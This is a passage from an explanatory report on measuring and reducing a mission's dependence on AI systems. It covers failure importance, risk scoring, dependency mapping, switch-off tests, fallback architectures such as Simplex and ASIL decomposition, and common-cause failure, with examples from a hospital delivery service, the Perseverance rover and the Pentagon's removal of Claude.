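An organisation can also use the measure to see which other components need attention. If the planner works on about 97 per cent of days, the vans' importance is about 0.97 without the fallback and over 0.99 with it. The planner and the vans were nearly equal in importance before the fallback was added, but the vans are now about ten times as important, so the service's next improvement should perhaps be a spare van.

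The figures also give a rough estimate of what would happen if the planner were withdrawn. With the fallback in use every day, the service would fail on 10.9 per cent of days, or about ten days in three months. This assumes that the dispatchers work as well in the twelfth week as in the first.

These results assume that somebody notices the failure and that the components fail independently. Because of the first assumption, 0.099 applies to outages and withdrawals but not to silent failures. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's original definition is unusable when components can fail from a common cause, although analysts sometimes still compare the mission's chances of success with and without the component. If one power cut can stop both the planner and the dispatcher's telephone, the true importance is higher than 0.099.

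### Adding up risk scores

Many organisations don't know their systems' failure rates, so they score their risks instead. The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, or DAGR, uses such scores to assess dependence between AI systems. It is voluntary, and the department does not intend it as a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the hospital service added an AI system to forecast demand for blood, and the route planner used its forecasts. An assessor who looked only at the planner would miss the forecasting errors that affect it.

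Under DAGR, the assessor lists each system's risks and scores them on a grid of probability and consequence. A "likely" risk with "extreme" consequences scores 12. If a safeguard makes it "very unlikely", the score falls to 4. The assessor adds up the scores within each of six categories, such as social and economic risks, and then judges how strongly one system influences the other, as a percentage. If the forecaster has a social score of 7 after safeguards and its influence on the planner is 30 per cent, the assessor adds 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 to the planner's social score. Influence can also run both ways at different strengths, as in the guide's example, where one system has 30 per cent influence over another, which has 70 per cent influence over the first.

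It makes sense to trace risk from one system to another, but the arithmetic is unsound because the scores are *ordinal*, which means they rank risks without showing how far apart they are. Suppose one system has three risks that each score 3, and another has a single risk that scores 8. The totals are 9 and 8, so the first system looks worse. But the grid's designer could have given the smaller risks a 2 without changing the order of any risks. The totals would then be 6 and 8, and the second system would look worse.

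Multiplying the scores has the same problem. A fall from 12 to 4 doesn't necessarily mean that the risk fell by two thirds, because "likely" covers probabilities from about 51 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" covers everything up to about 20 per cent. The risk may have fallen from 80 per cent to 1 per cent, or only from 51 to 20. The 30 per cent is also a judgement, and it isn't the probability of any particular event. At the end of the year, the hospital service can compare a forecast of 6.2 failed days with the actual number, but nothing that happens during the year could show that 2.1 was wrong.

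Kujawski and Miller found that such arithmetic gives odd results in the Mission Dependency Index, which the US Navy, the Coast Guard and NASA used to rank their buildings. In the index's basic score, a remote air traffic control centre gets 2.8 and a steam plant on a base far from any fighting gets 3.6. The centre's work can't stop for a moment, but the plant scores higher because its work is harder to move elsewhere. Under the full formula, if a building that relies on one outside service comes to rely on nine more, less important ones, its score falls from 93.9 to 91.0, because the formula averages the services. Kujawski and Miller note that the Navy's older risk grid used letters and Roman numerals so that analysts wouldn't multiply them.

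Scores are quick to produce, however. An hour's interview with a manager was usually enough for the main part of the index. An organisation with forty AI systems may reasonably use a grid to pick the five that need a proper analysis, as long as it doesn't treat the total score as a measure of its dependence.

### Business impact analysis

The interview behind the Mission Dependency Index asked how long a building's work could stop without harming the mission, and whether the work could continue somewhere else. Both questions are useful even without the index's formula. Kujawski and Miller objected that the index scored the two answers separately, when what matters is whether the work can resume elsewhere before the stoppage harms the mission. If a hospital's life-support machine fails, a replacement in the next building doesn't help the patient unless it can be connected in time.

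An organisation can use *business impact analysis* to ask similar questions about everything it relies on. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for computer systems. Leaders decide which functions the mission can't do without. The people responsible for each system then record in a central register how its loss or degradation would affect those functions, who owns the system and whom to call.

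Organisations have mostly used the analysis to decide how fast they must restore a system after a breakdown. Quinn and colleagues extend it to cases where information is altered or disclosed while the system keeps running. Without this extension, the hospital service's analysis would leave out the silent failures, which cause 3.0 of its 6.2 failed days.

For the route planner, the register would need an entry for each length of interruption. If the planner stops an hour before the first vans leave, the mission is safe if a dispatcher can plan the urgent routes in forty minutes, but not if the work takes two hours, however good the resulting plan. The four grades of CERT/CC's scale, from degraded to mission failure, are convenient for describing the effects after an hour, a day and a month. Some regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance, which is the longest interruption the firm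 can accept.

Unlike FMECA, this analysis doesn't require an estimate of how often the AI will fail. That makes it easier to do, but the service also needs to know how likely each interruption is before it can choose between safeguards, because a ruinous interruption may be very unlikely.

### Dependency mapping

An impact analysis covers only the AI systems the organisation knows it uses. *Dependency mapping* looks for the rest by working down from the mission. *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness* (2016), by Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, links a military mission's objectives to the tasks that achieve them, the tasks to the information they require, and the information to particular computers and programs. Analysts can then follow the links upwards from a failed program to the objectives it threatens.

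For the hospital service, the map would start with urgent deliveries arriving on time and lead down to the route plan, the list of requests, the road closures and the planner. It might also show that the dispatcher's list of urgent requests comes from the planner's own screen. The manual fallback would then fail along with the AI system it is supposed to replace, and its 90 per cent success rate would be misleading. Printing the list every hour would solve the problem.

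The most dangerous dependencies are often indirect. Google engineers writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, described a search for customer-facing services that depended on internal systems with no reliability target. The team running such a system may not know that its failure can bring down a public service.

AI models are easy to overlook in the same way, because suppliers build them into other products. In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Even reporting was difficult, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), because software companies subcontract to one another and a user may not be able to tell that an application relies on Claude. By then the Pentagon had moved its own deadline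 from 2 to 29 September, and the Air Force had taken until 21 May to issue its removal order. An organisation that starts its map only after a withdrawal will spend much of its notice period finding out where it relies on the model.

### How dependence grows without a record

Even a good map goes out of date, often without any change to the AI system. Suppose the hospital service first tries its route planner as a pilot. Dispatchers still plan the routes by hand every morning and compare them with the planner's, so an outage is harmless on most days and its β is about 0.1. The service's risk register correctly lists the planner as a low-criticality trial.

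After six months, the two plans nearly always agree, and the dispatchers stop making their own. When a dispatcher retires, the service doesn't hire another. Hospitals notice that blood now arrives faster, so they keep less in store and order later. Each decision is sensible, and none looks like a decision about AI. The register still lists the planner as a trial, and the planner fails as often as it did during the pilot. But β for outages has risen from 0.1 to 0.8, so the expected number of failed days from outages has risen from 0.4 to 3.2 a year.

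Something similar may have happened at the Pentagon. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Claude was until recently the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, and staff came to favour it because it was easy to use. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes Claude's late removal to its presence in several systems. A popular tool with no rival can become essential without anyone planning it. Neither account shows whether the Pentagon had tracked its growing reliance on Claude, though its question to Boeing and Lockheed Martin suggests that it didn't know how much its contractors relied on it.

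Part of the dependence is in people's habits, which a software inventory won't show. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that technicians could replace one model with another on a classified network in minutes, but that retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer.

The Department of Defense's FMECA procedure requires analysts to update their work when the design changes. That rule is too narrow for AI, because the use can change while the design stays the same. The service should also repeat its analysis when it cuts staff, drops a manual step or gives the planner a new kind of delivery. According to the procedure's foreword, engineers had made limited use of such analyses to improve designs, mainly because the analyses came too late and analysts worked in isolation. An annual review by someone who never speaks to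 the dispatchers would probably lead to few improvements for the same reasons.

### The planned switch-off test

The most direct way to find out whether the mission needs an AI system is to switch the system off and watch what happens. Google did this with Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on many computers coordinate. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams at Google built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public could see. The engineers who ran Chubby couldn't rewrite other teams' programs, so they began to shut it down deliberately.

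The blog post *Why Google Crashes their own Service* explains the method with invented figures. In its example, Chubby's target is 99.995 per cent availability, but it has achieved 99.9999 per cent. The target allows about 26 minutes of interruption a year and Chubby has used about half a minute, so its engineers can use some of the remaining time for a planned outage. Teams that depend on Chubby too heavily then find out soon after adding the dependency, while it is still easy to remove.

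The hospital service could switch its planner off on a quiet morning, with someone ready to turn it back on. It would record how long the dispatcher took to produce the first routes and whether every urgent delivery arrived on time. The test would provide evidence about β based on the service's own staff, roads and telephones. It would also immediately reveal problems such as the retired dispatcher and the list that exists only on the planner's screen.

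A few successful tests don't prove much, however. A fallback that works only 80 per cent of the time has about a one in nine chance of passing ten tests in a row. Tests on quiet mornings also don't show much about how the fallback would work on a holiday weekend in heavy snow, and staff who know the date may prepare for it. A service that delivers blood can't simply run a surprise test on its worst day, so it will always know less about the conditions that matter most. It can make the tests harder in steps, for example by switching the AI system off only for routine deliveries at first, and later for a whole day.

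Switching the planner off also doesn't test for silent failures. To do that, the service could give a deliberately wrong plan to the people or programs that check plans, and stop it before any van leaves if they miss the error.

### Why β is usually a judgement

Even with such tests, the service will have to guess part of β. The Department of Defense describes β as the analyst's judgement and offers only broad guidance. An "actual loss" has a β of 1, a "probable loss" anything between 0.1 and 1, and a "possible loss" anything up to 0.1. With the fallback in place but no check, a silent failure of the planner is a probable loss. Under this guidance, the service could therefore arrive at any total from about 1.0 to 6.4 failed days a year, compared with the illustrative 3.4.

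This range narrows slowly because the planner has only four outages a year. If three of them led to failed days, the 95 per cent confidence interval for β would still run from about 0.2 to 0.99. By the time the service had recorded enough outages for a good estimate, it would probably have a different model and different staff.

The record of silent failures is also biased, because the service hears about a wrong plan when a hospital complains, but rarely when the plan did no harm. Its records will therefore show too few silent failures and overstate the share that ruined the day. These errors partly cancel out, so the service may know its number of failed days quite well without knowing how often its planner is wrong or how often a wrong plan ruins the day.

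The service also cannot work out β by studying the model. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that many AI systems are too complex and opaque for engineers to describe their behaviour fully, especially in rare situations missing from the training data. Valiaveedu suggests testing a system separately in each range of conditions and recording a failure probability and its uncertainty for each. A system that keeps learning would need new measurements after every adjustment. This proposal has no measured results, and it would mainly improve the estimate of how often the AI fails. Whether a failure defeats the mission also depends on the day's requests and on who is at work.

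A judgement can still be good enough to act on. Rausand advises starting with rough estimates, then spending most of the effort on better data for the components that turn out to matter. Once the hospital service has its fallback, doubling the outage β from 0.1 to 0.2 would add only 0.4 failed days a year, while the uncertainty about silent failures amounts to more than five days a year. The service should therefore spend its time on the silent failures. It could have a dispatcher check a few hundred old plans for mistakes, then count how many of the faulty ones would have made an urgent delivery late.

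## Which designs make a mission less dependent on the AI?

Some designs take essential work away from the AI system or stop its bad output before it does harm. Others keep the mission going after the system fails. Most help with only some kinds of failure, so before choosing one, an organisation has to know whether it is trying to survive an outage, a withdrawal or a silent failure.

### Giving the AI a smaller role

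The simplest design keeps the AI system away from work the mission can't do without. The hospital service could let its planner handle only the deliveries that can wait, and have a dispatcher plan the urgent ones by hand every morning. An outage, a withdrawal or a wrong plan would then delay routine deliveries without causing a failed day, and the dispatchers would stay in practice. Both plans would still draw on the same vans, so the service would have to set aside enough for the urgent deliveries first. Otherwise, a bad routine plan could send every van to the wrong end of the county.

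The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sorts software into five categories by how much control it has. It combines the category with the severity of the accident that the software could contribute to, which gives an index for how thoroughly to examine the software, from 1 (most work) to 5 (none).

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
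|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
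| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A negligible one costs less than $100,000 and causes nobody to miss a day's work. At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety tests. If developers skip work required at index 1, the programme's manager must either pay for it or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. These rules come from the 2012 edition, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended edition as the current one.

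Where a failure could kill someone, moving software from the autonomous to the semi-autonomous category leaves the index at 1. Redundant safeguards lower it to 2, so the developers no longer have to analyse the code. This matters for AI because analysing its code reveals little about what it will do. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that data, rather than the instructions that govern conventional software, determine how a machine learning component behaves. The standard requires code analysis in the roles where an AI system is hardest to justify.

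The categories reflect both how much authority the software has and how much people depend on it. A dispatcher's approval is not enough to put the route planner in category 3, because the standard also requires independent safeguards. Software that only displays information belongs in category 2 if the operator has to act on it immediately, much like the grid assistant whose advice a tired operator accepted. The scheme covers only accidents, so the program that lays out a newspaper would be in category 5, even though the paper could not appear without it.

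ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies uses of AI by *usage level*. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system while it runs. At level B, engineers use the AI only to develop such a system. Each of these levels is split by whether the AI can make decisions automatically (A1 and B1) or not (A2 and B2). At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often. At level D, the designers have separated the AI from the safety function so that it can't affect it.

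The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes by whether engineers can assure it with existing safety standards, with additional known methods, or not at all. A designer can do little to move an AI system out of the third class, but may be able to move it from level A1 to C or D by giving the safety function to something else.

TR 5469 contains guidance but no binding requirements. The first part of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for processes, methods and architectures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The third part contains examples, and the comment period for a draft of it closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

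### Deciding on several inputs

If the AI has to keep an essential role, the organisation can make sure that no decision depends on a single output. For example, a car that misreads an altered stop sign can still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic. The designer lists the facts that a decision depends on, finds a second source for each, and decides beforehand what to do when the sources disagree.

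When several sources answer the same question, a majority vote can be much more reliable than any one of them. If three sensors are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, two or more will be wrong at once only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

A vote doesn't work for route plans, because two good planners may choose different routes. But the hospital service can check the facts behind a plan. A clerk could compare the planned urgent stops with the hospitals' own orders, the roads with the highway authority's list of closures, and the loads with a count of the stock at the depot. If any comparison fails, the vans wait.

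This rule catches many silent failures, but it also stops some good plans. Suppose each comparison wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good plans. Together the comparisons would reject nearly 6 per cent, or about 21 plans a year. If the service replaced each one with its manual fallback, which has a β of 0.1, the false alarms would cause about two failed days a year. The check prevents 2.4 failed days in the illustrative figures, which assumed no false alarms, so this would cancel most of its benefit. A better rule is to telephone about the one disputed stop or road, and to plan by hand only if the call confirms the error.

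NASA's Perseverance rover calculates its position on Mars more than once and accepts a result only if two calculations agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a processor on the rover finds the position by comparing pictures of the rover's surroundings with a map made from orbit. The rover repeats the calculation because at least 46 bits of the processor's memory are unreliable. On 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical results, so the rover adopted the new position.

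Repeating the calculation protects the rover from random memory errors, but not from a mistake in the map, since every run uses the same map and would give the same wrong position. The hospital service would have this problem if the highway authority's list and the planner's road data both came from one faulty database. Extra inputs also don't help with outages, and can make them more common if the service stops working whenever any input is missing.

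### A simple controller that takes over at a boundary

In a physical system, engineers can often measure how close the machine is to danger. They can then let an AI system run the machine and have a simpler controller take over while it can still keep the machine safe. This is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. *Run-time assurance* is a broader name for such designs.

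The design has three parts. An advanced controller, such as an AI system, normally runs the machine. A baseline controller does less, but is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge. The engineers first work out the *recoverable region*, which is every condition from which the baseline controller can still keep the machine safe. The monitor then repeats the same steps many times a second:

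1. It measures the machine's present condition.
2. It calculates every condition the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the AI does.
3. If all of these are in the recoverable region, it leaves the AI in charge.
4. If any of them is outside the region, it hands control to the baseline controller now.

Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse robot towards a shelf, and the baseline controller can only brake. The robot is *d* metres from the shelf and moves at speed *v*. The monitor checks every *T* seconds, the AI can accelerate the robot by at most *a*, and the brakes slow it by *b*. The monitor must switch to the brakes when

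*d ≤ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b*

The first two terms give the furthest the robot could travel before the next check, and the last term gives its stopping distance from the speed it could reach by then. At 2 metres a second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop if its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared. But if the monitor checks ten times a second and the AI can accelerate the robot by 1 metre per second squared, the monitor has to switch when the robot is about 1.31 metres from the shelf. If it switched at 1 metre, the robot could hit the shelf.

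The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regained control as soon as the robot was just outside the limit, control could pass back and forth several times a second. Designers therefore require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away, or have a person approve the return.

The safety argument depends on the monitor, the baseline controller and the measurements, not on how the AI works. Engineers can therefore replace the model without verifying everything again, provided the new model can't move the machine faster than the calculation assumes. This helps considerably when a supplier updates its model every few months.

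*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes similar patterns in a draft of TR 5469. A non-AI backup can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, and in some systems it is enough for the backup to do nothing. A supervisor can also restrict the AI to actions known to be safe. The draft uses voting among several machine learning components only when neither a safe backup nor safe limits exist.

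Perseverance has such a boundary for steep ground. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, report that the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, was at first limited to planning routes that would tilt the rover by no more than 16 degrees. In 2024 the team raised this limit to 20 degrees and then, after thousands of simulated drives, to 24. The rover also checks its actual tilt eight times a second and interrupts the drive if the tilt exceeds a separate limit, which stayed at 25 degrees. The team could give AutoNav more freedom because this fixed limit still protected the rover from a bad plan.

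Stopping is a good baseline for a rover, which can usually wait a day for new instructions. It is a poor one for the hospital service, because patients would go without blood while the vans sat safely in the depot. Keeping the mission going requires a different baseline from the one used for safety, and it cannot be as simple.

The service can still use the switching rule, with time in place of distance. Suppose the vans leave at 7 a.m. and the dispatcher needs five minutes to collect the map and the list of requests, then 40 minutes to plan the urgent routes. Manual planning must then begin by 6.15. Suppose also that a clerk looks for a checked plan every ten minutes, starting on the hour. If there is no plan at 6.10, the dispatcher has to start then, even if the planner seems about to recover, because the next check at 6.20 would be too late.

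Simplex handles outages, and silent failures that bring the machine measurably closer to danger. It misses errors that stay within the boundary, such as the warehouse robot safely delivering the wrong box. It also fails if the monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the AI, or if nobody can say where the recoverable region ends. The last problem is common in office work, where no instrument measures how close a bad loan decision has brought a bank to harm.

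### A path that uses no AI

If stopping would defeat the mission, the organisation needs another way to finish the work. On many airliners, if the hydraulic system fails, the pilots can release the locks and let the landing gear drop under its own weight. This backup usually can't raise the gear again, but the pilots don't need that to land. A backup without AI can be just as limited, as long as it delivers the essential part of the mission.

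To build a path that works without the AI, the organisation follows the work from request to result and replaces every step that needs the AI, since forgetting one can stop the whole path. In the hospital service, the dispatcher needs a map, a printed list of requests and a stock count that doesn't come from the planner, and the drivers must be able to follow a plan that isn't on the planner's app.

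General-purpose AI makes this harder because an organisation may use one model for many unrelated jobs. Suppose the model behind the route planner also turns the hospitals' emails into requests and forecasts demand for blood. If the supplier withdraws it, the service loses all three functions at once. The fallback's 90 per cent success rate depends on the dispatcher starting with a usable list of requests. A dispatcher who first has to read 200 emails will succeed less often, so the service has to test the replacements for all three functions together.

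A fallback may also introduce new dangers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, notes that some protective measures can themselves be sources of risk. For instance, a telephone line for urgent requests would give a fraudster a way around the ordering system's identity checks.

*MIL-STD-882E* ranks procedures and training last of five forms of protection, after warning devices, and advises against relying on them alone to prevent accidents that could kill. A manual fallback consists mostly of procedures and training, but the service can strengthen it by preparing part of the work in advance. Printed routes from the depot to each hospital, with an alternative for every bridge, would leave the dispatcher to decide only which van goes where. A small conventional program that finds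 the shortest route would also help, as long as it runs on a computer the planner doesn't use.

The Perseverance team kept an older procedure when it introduced a faster one. Before the rover grinds a patch of rock for study, engineers have to check that its arm can reach the target safely. A new software tool cut this check from hours to seconds, and the whole operation from three planning cycles to two. According to Verma and colleagues, the team kept the three-cycle version for difficult sites but didn't need it for any of the first six patches.

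A way to carry out the mission without AI, such as using a map, is the best protection against a long withdrawal of the AI, because no supplier can switch it off. It helps with silent failures only after something else has revealed the error.

### Splitting a requirement between independent parts

ISO 26262, the car makers' standard that lets two independent parts share a safety requirement, has four *automotive safety integrity levels*, or ASILs, from A (the least strict) to D. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which demands only ordinary quality control. *ASIL decomposition* permits these splits:

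| Level of the original requirement | Permitted levels for the two parts |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Engineers start with one requirement, for example that a car must not brake hard for no reason on a motorway. They design two parts that can each satisfy it alone. An AI vision system might request emergency braking, while a conventional radar program blocks the request unless the radar also detects an obstacle. If either part works correctly, the car won't brake for a shadow. The engineers assign the levels, show that the parts are independent, and test the combined system at the original level.

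Splitting a D into D and QM suits an AI part that nobody can verify, because the conventional part has to meet the full requirement. Splitting it into two Bs would make the conventional part cheaper to develop, but the engineers would have to show that the AI meets level B. With either split, the targets for random hardware failures still apply to the whole function.

A split that helps with one requirement may harm another. The same car must also brake when there really is an obstacle, and the design is worse at this than a single part because the car doesn't brake if either the vision system or the radar misses the obstacle. Similarly, the hospital service's check makes a bad plan less likely to leave the depot but a late plan more likely. Engineers therefore have to examine each requirement separately.

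Parts are independent if they have no common-cause failures and a failure in one doesn't cause a failure in the other. Suppose each of two parts fails once in 1,000 uses. If they are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if 1 per cent of each part's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they will fail together about 11 times in a million. Improving the parts separately would then help very little, because the shared cause produces about 10 of those 11 failures.

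Engineers searching for shared causes of failure in AI have to look beyond power supplies and computers. Two models may have learned from the same data or from examples labelled under the same mistaken rule. Egawa and Mariani list ways to reduce this risk, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. A conventional part avoids many of the shared causes, although it may still use the same camera. It is harder to say whether two AI models can be independent enough.

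The method can reduce both outages and silent failures, depending on how the engineers word the requirement. It works best for narrow requirements that an engineer can test, such as never braking for a shadow. The hospital service would have trouble splitting "plan good routes", but could split "no plan goes out unless it includes every urgent request".

### Degraded modes, buffers and limits on use

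For a degraded mode, the organisation has to list the work to drop and decide who may start the mode and how long it can last.

The hospital service can put off routine deliveries for only one day, so those postponed on Monday become urgent on Tuesday. If the planner is still out on Wednesday, the dispatcher may have far more urgent routes to plan than the fallback was meant for. The earlier estimate of about ten failed days in a three-month withdrawal would then be too low. The service therefore needs a second degraded mode for long interruptions, perhaps with fixed rounds that visit every hospital twice a week and extra vans for emergencies.

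The Perseverance rover provides a rare measurement of how a mission performs in a degraded mode. Between March and May 2024, it crossed ground that was too complex for AutoNav, and human planners sent it only as far as they could safely see. Verma and colleagues report that it covered an average of 43 metres a day over 35 drives, about a third of the 130 metres it averaged over 143 AutoNav drives. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of losing AutoNav, because this ground would have slowed any driver. Meanwhile, the team had time to adjust AutoNav's settings and find a way into a flat river valley, where the rover could drive itself again.

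A *buffer* is a reserve of stock or time that delays the harm from a failure. If the hospitals kept more blood, fewer of their requests would be urgent, and a missing or wrong plan would be less likely to cause a failed day. If larger stores halved that chance for every kind of failure, the service with the manual fallback but no independent check would have 1.7 failed days a year instead of 3.4. Silent failures would have caused 1.5 of the 1.7 days avoided.

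A buffer protects a hospital even if nobody has noticed that the plan is wrong, while most other measures against silent failures have to detect the error first. But a buffer can also hide an error. If the planner sends a hospital slightly too little every day, its buffer will shrink for weeks before anyone complains, and by then several hospitals may be short at once. Each hospital should therefore report its stock as well as its requests, so that a steady fall gives a warning.

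The shelf life of the goods limits the size of a buffer. Refrigerated red blood cells keep for about five or six weeks, but platelets, which help blood to clot, keep for only about a week. The service can also gain time by making the plan the evening before. That leaves the whole night to check the plan and replace it if necessary, but the plan then misses requests and road closures that come in overnight.

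An organisation can also limit where it uses the AI. The hospital service could use the planner on ordinary days and plan by hand in heavy snow, because the planner has never been tested in those conditions. This requires a person or a simple rule to determine when conditions have changed. A forecast of more than five centimetres of snow is a better trigger than the planner's own confidence, which may be high even when the planner is wrong.

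Limiting how much an AI system handles at once reduces the damage that builds up before anyone detects an error, as slower buying would have done at Zillow. The hospital service could introduce a new version of its planner at one depot and wait two weeks before using it at the others. This may not reduce the number of failed days, since a single missed urgent delivery makes the day a failure, but it would put fewer patients at risk on each failed day.

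### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. For the previous 28 years, human planners had studied pictures of the terrain and set waypoints, the places where a rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

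Nobody can steer a Mars rover live from Earth, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. A bad route can end a mission. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. An outage of the planning model would do the mission little harm, since the rover could stay where it was, but a bad route that nobody noticed could lose the rover.

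Claude worked from orbital images and terrain slope data. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings engineers use to monitor a spacecraft's condition. NASA JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

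The digital twin was a strong check on the commands, but perhaps a weaker one on the terrain. If it used the same orbital maps as Claude, it would have repeated any errors in them. The human rover drivers had better evidence, because they also looked at pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that the plans needed only minor changes.

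The drivers also chose the first stretch of the 10 December route themselves from the rover's pictures, as NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows. People therefore shaped the route that the rover received. NASA JPL announced that the AI created a route without the input of human planners, which is a fair description only of Claude's draft.

On Mars, AutoNav provided further protection. It could choose a path only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. Within them, the rover compared possible paths from moment to moment, as an animation in NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows. It needed to do this because orbital pictures don't show every rock. When the rover crossed a boulder field in 2023, it drove 759 metres instead of the direct 520. Much of the difference came from steering around rocks that didn't appear in the orbital pictures, according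 to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

AutoNav is better at avoiding rocks than at judging sand. In autumn 2024, human planners sent the rover up a hill that looked easy, but the ground was so loose that the wheels slipped past the rover's safety limit, which ended many drives early. Maimone and colleagues describe how the drivers eventually found a firmer way up, partly by driving backwards and across the slope. The slip limit stopped drives planned by experienced people, and it would do the same for a route from Claude.

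Perseverance could do a lot without Claude. By 11 December 2025 it had driven over 42 kilometres, more than 90 per cent of them autonomously. NASA JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) explains that AutoNav can find a new way around an obstacle to a destination that people have set. But AutoNav detects only what is near the rover and can't plan far ahead. If Claude had been unavailable, the human planners would have drawn the route as usual. If no plan had arrived, the rover would probably have stayed parked and lost a day's driving.

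Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would plan a dangerous route. Human planners could also still do the whole job at the time, so Claude's criticality was low from the start. That could change if the method became routine. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route, and Anthropic says it would also reduce the time spent on training. The team that operates the rover lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025, partly because of layoffs and budget cuts, and Maimone and colleagues report that it could replace only 40 per cent of them. If a smaller team trained fewer route planners because Claude did most of the work, withdrawing Claude could lose the mission far more than one day's driving. Less than three months after the drives, President Trump ordered a stop to the use of Anthropic's technology, including at NASA.

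## Does a second AI system from another supplier help?

When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, it moved much of the work to other companies' models. A second AI system can take over nearly everything the first one did, whereas a dispatcher working from a map may manage only the urgent deliveries. But a backup helps only if it works when the main system fails, and two AI systems may fail together far more often than you would expect from their separate failure rates.

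Suppose the hospital service has route planners from two companies, and each is out of action on 1 per cent of days, which is close to its present planner's four outages a year. If the failures are independent, the second planner is also out on 1 per cent of the days when the first one is. The service then has no planner on 0.01 per cent of days, or about one day in 27 years. If both planners always fail on the same days, the service has no planner on 1 per cent of days, the same as with one planner.

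### The beta-factor model

Most real pairs of systems are somewhere in between. Engineers usually estimate their joint failures with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

The model divides each system's failures into two groups. A fraction *c* comes from shared causes that disable both systems at once, and the rest happen independently. (Engineers call this fraction β, but here β already means the chance that an AI failure defeats the mission.) If each system fails with probability *p*, then

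*chance that both fail = cp + (1 − c)²p²*

With *p* at 1 per cent and *c* at 10 per cent, the first term is 0.1 per cent and the second about 0.008 per cent. Both planners therefore fail on about 0.108 per cent of days, about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Shared fraction *c* | Days with no planner | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 27 years |
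| 1% | 0.02% | 14 years |
| 10% | 0.108% | 2½ years |
| 50% | 0.5% | 6½ months |
| 100% | 1% | 3 months |

Once *c* reaches a few per cent, adding more planners hardly helps. With *c* at 10 per cent, a third planner would reduce the share of days with no planner only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent.

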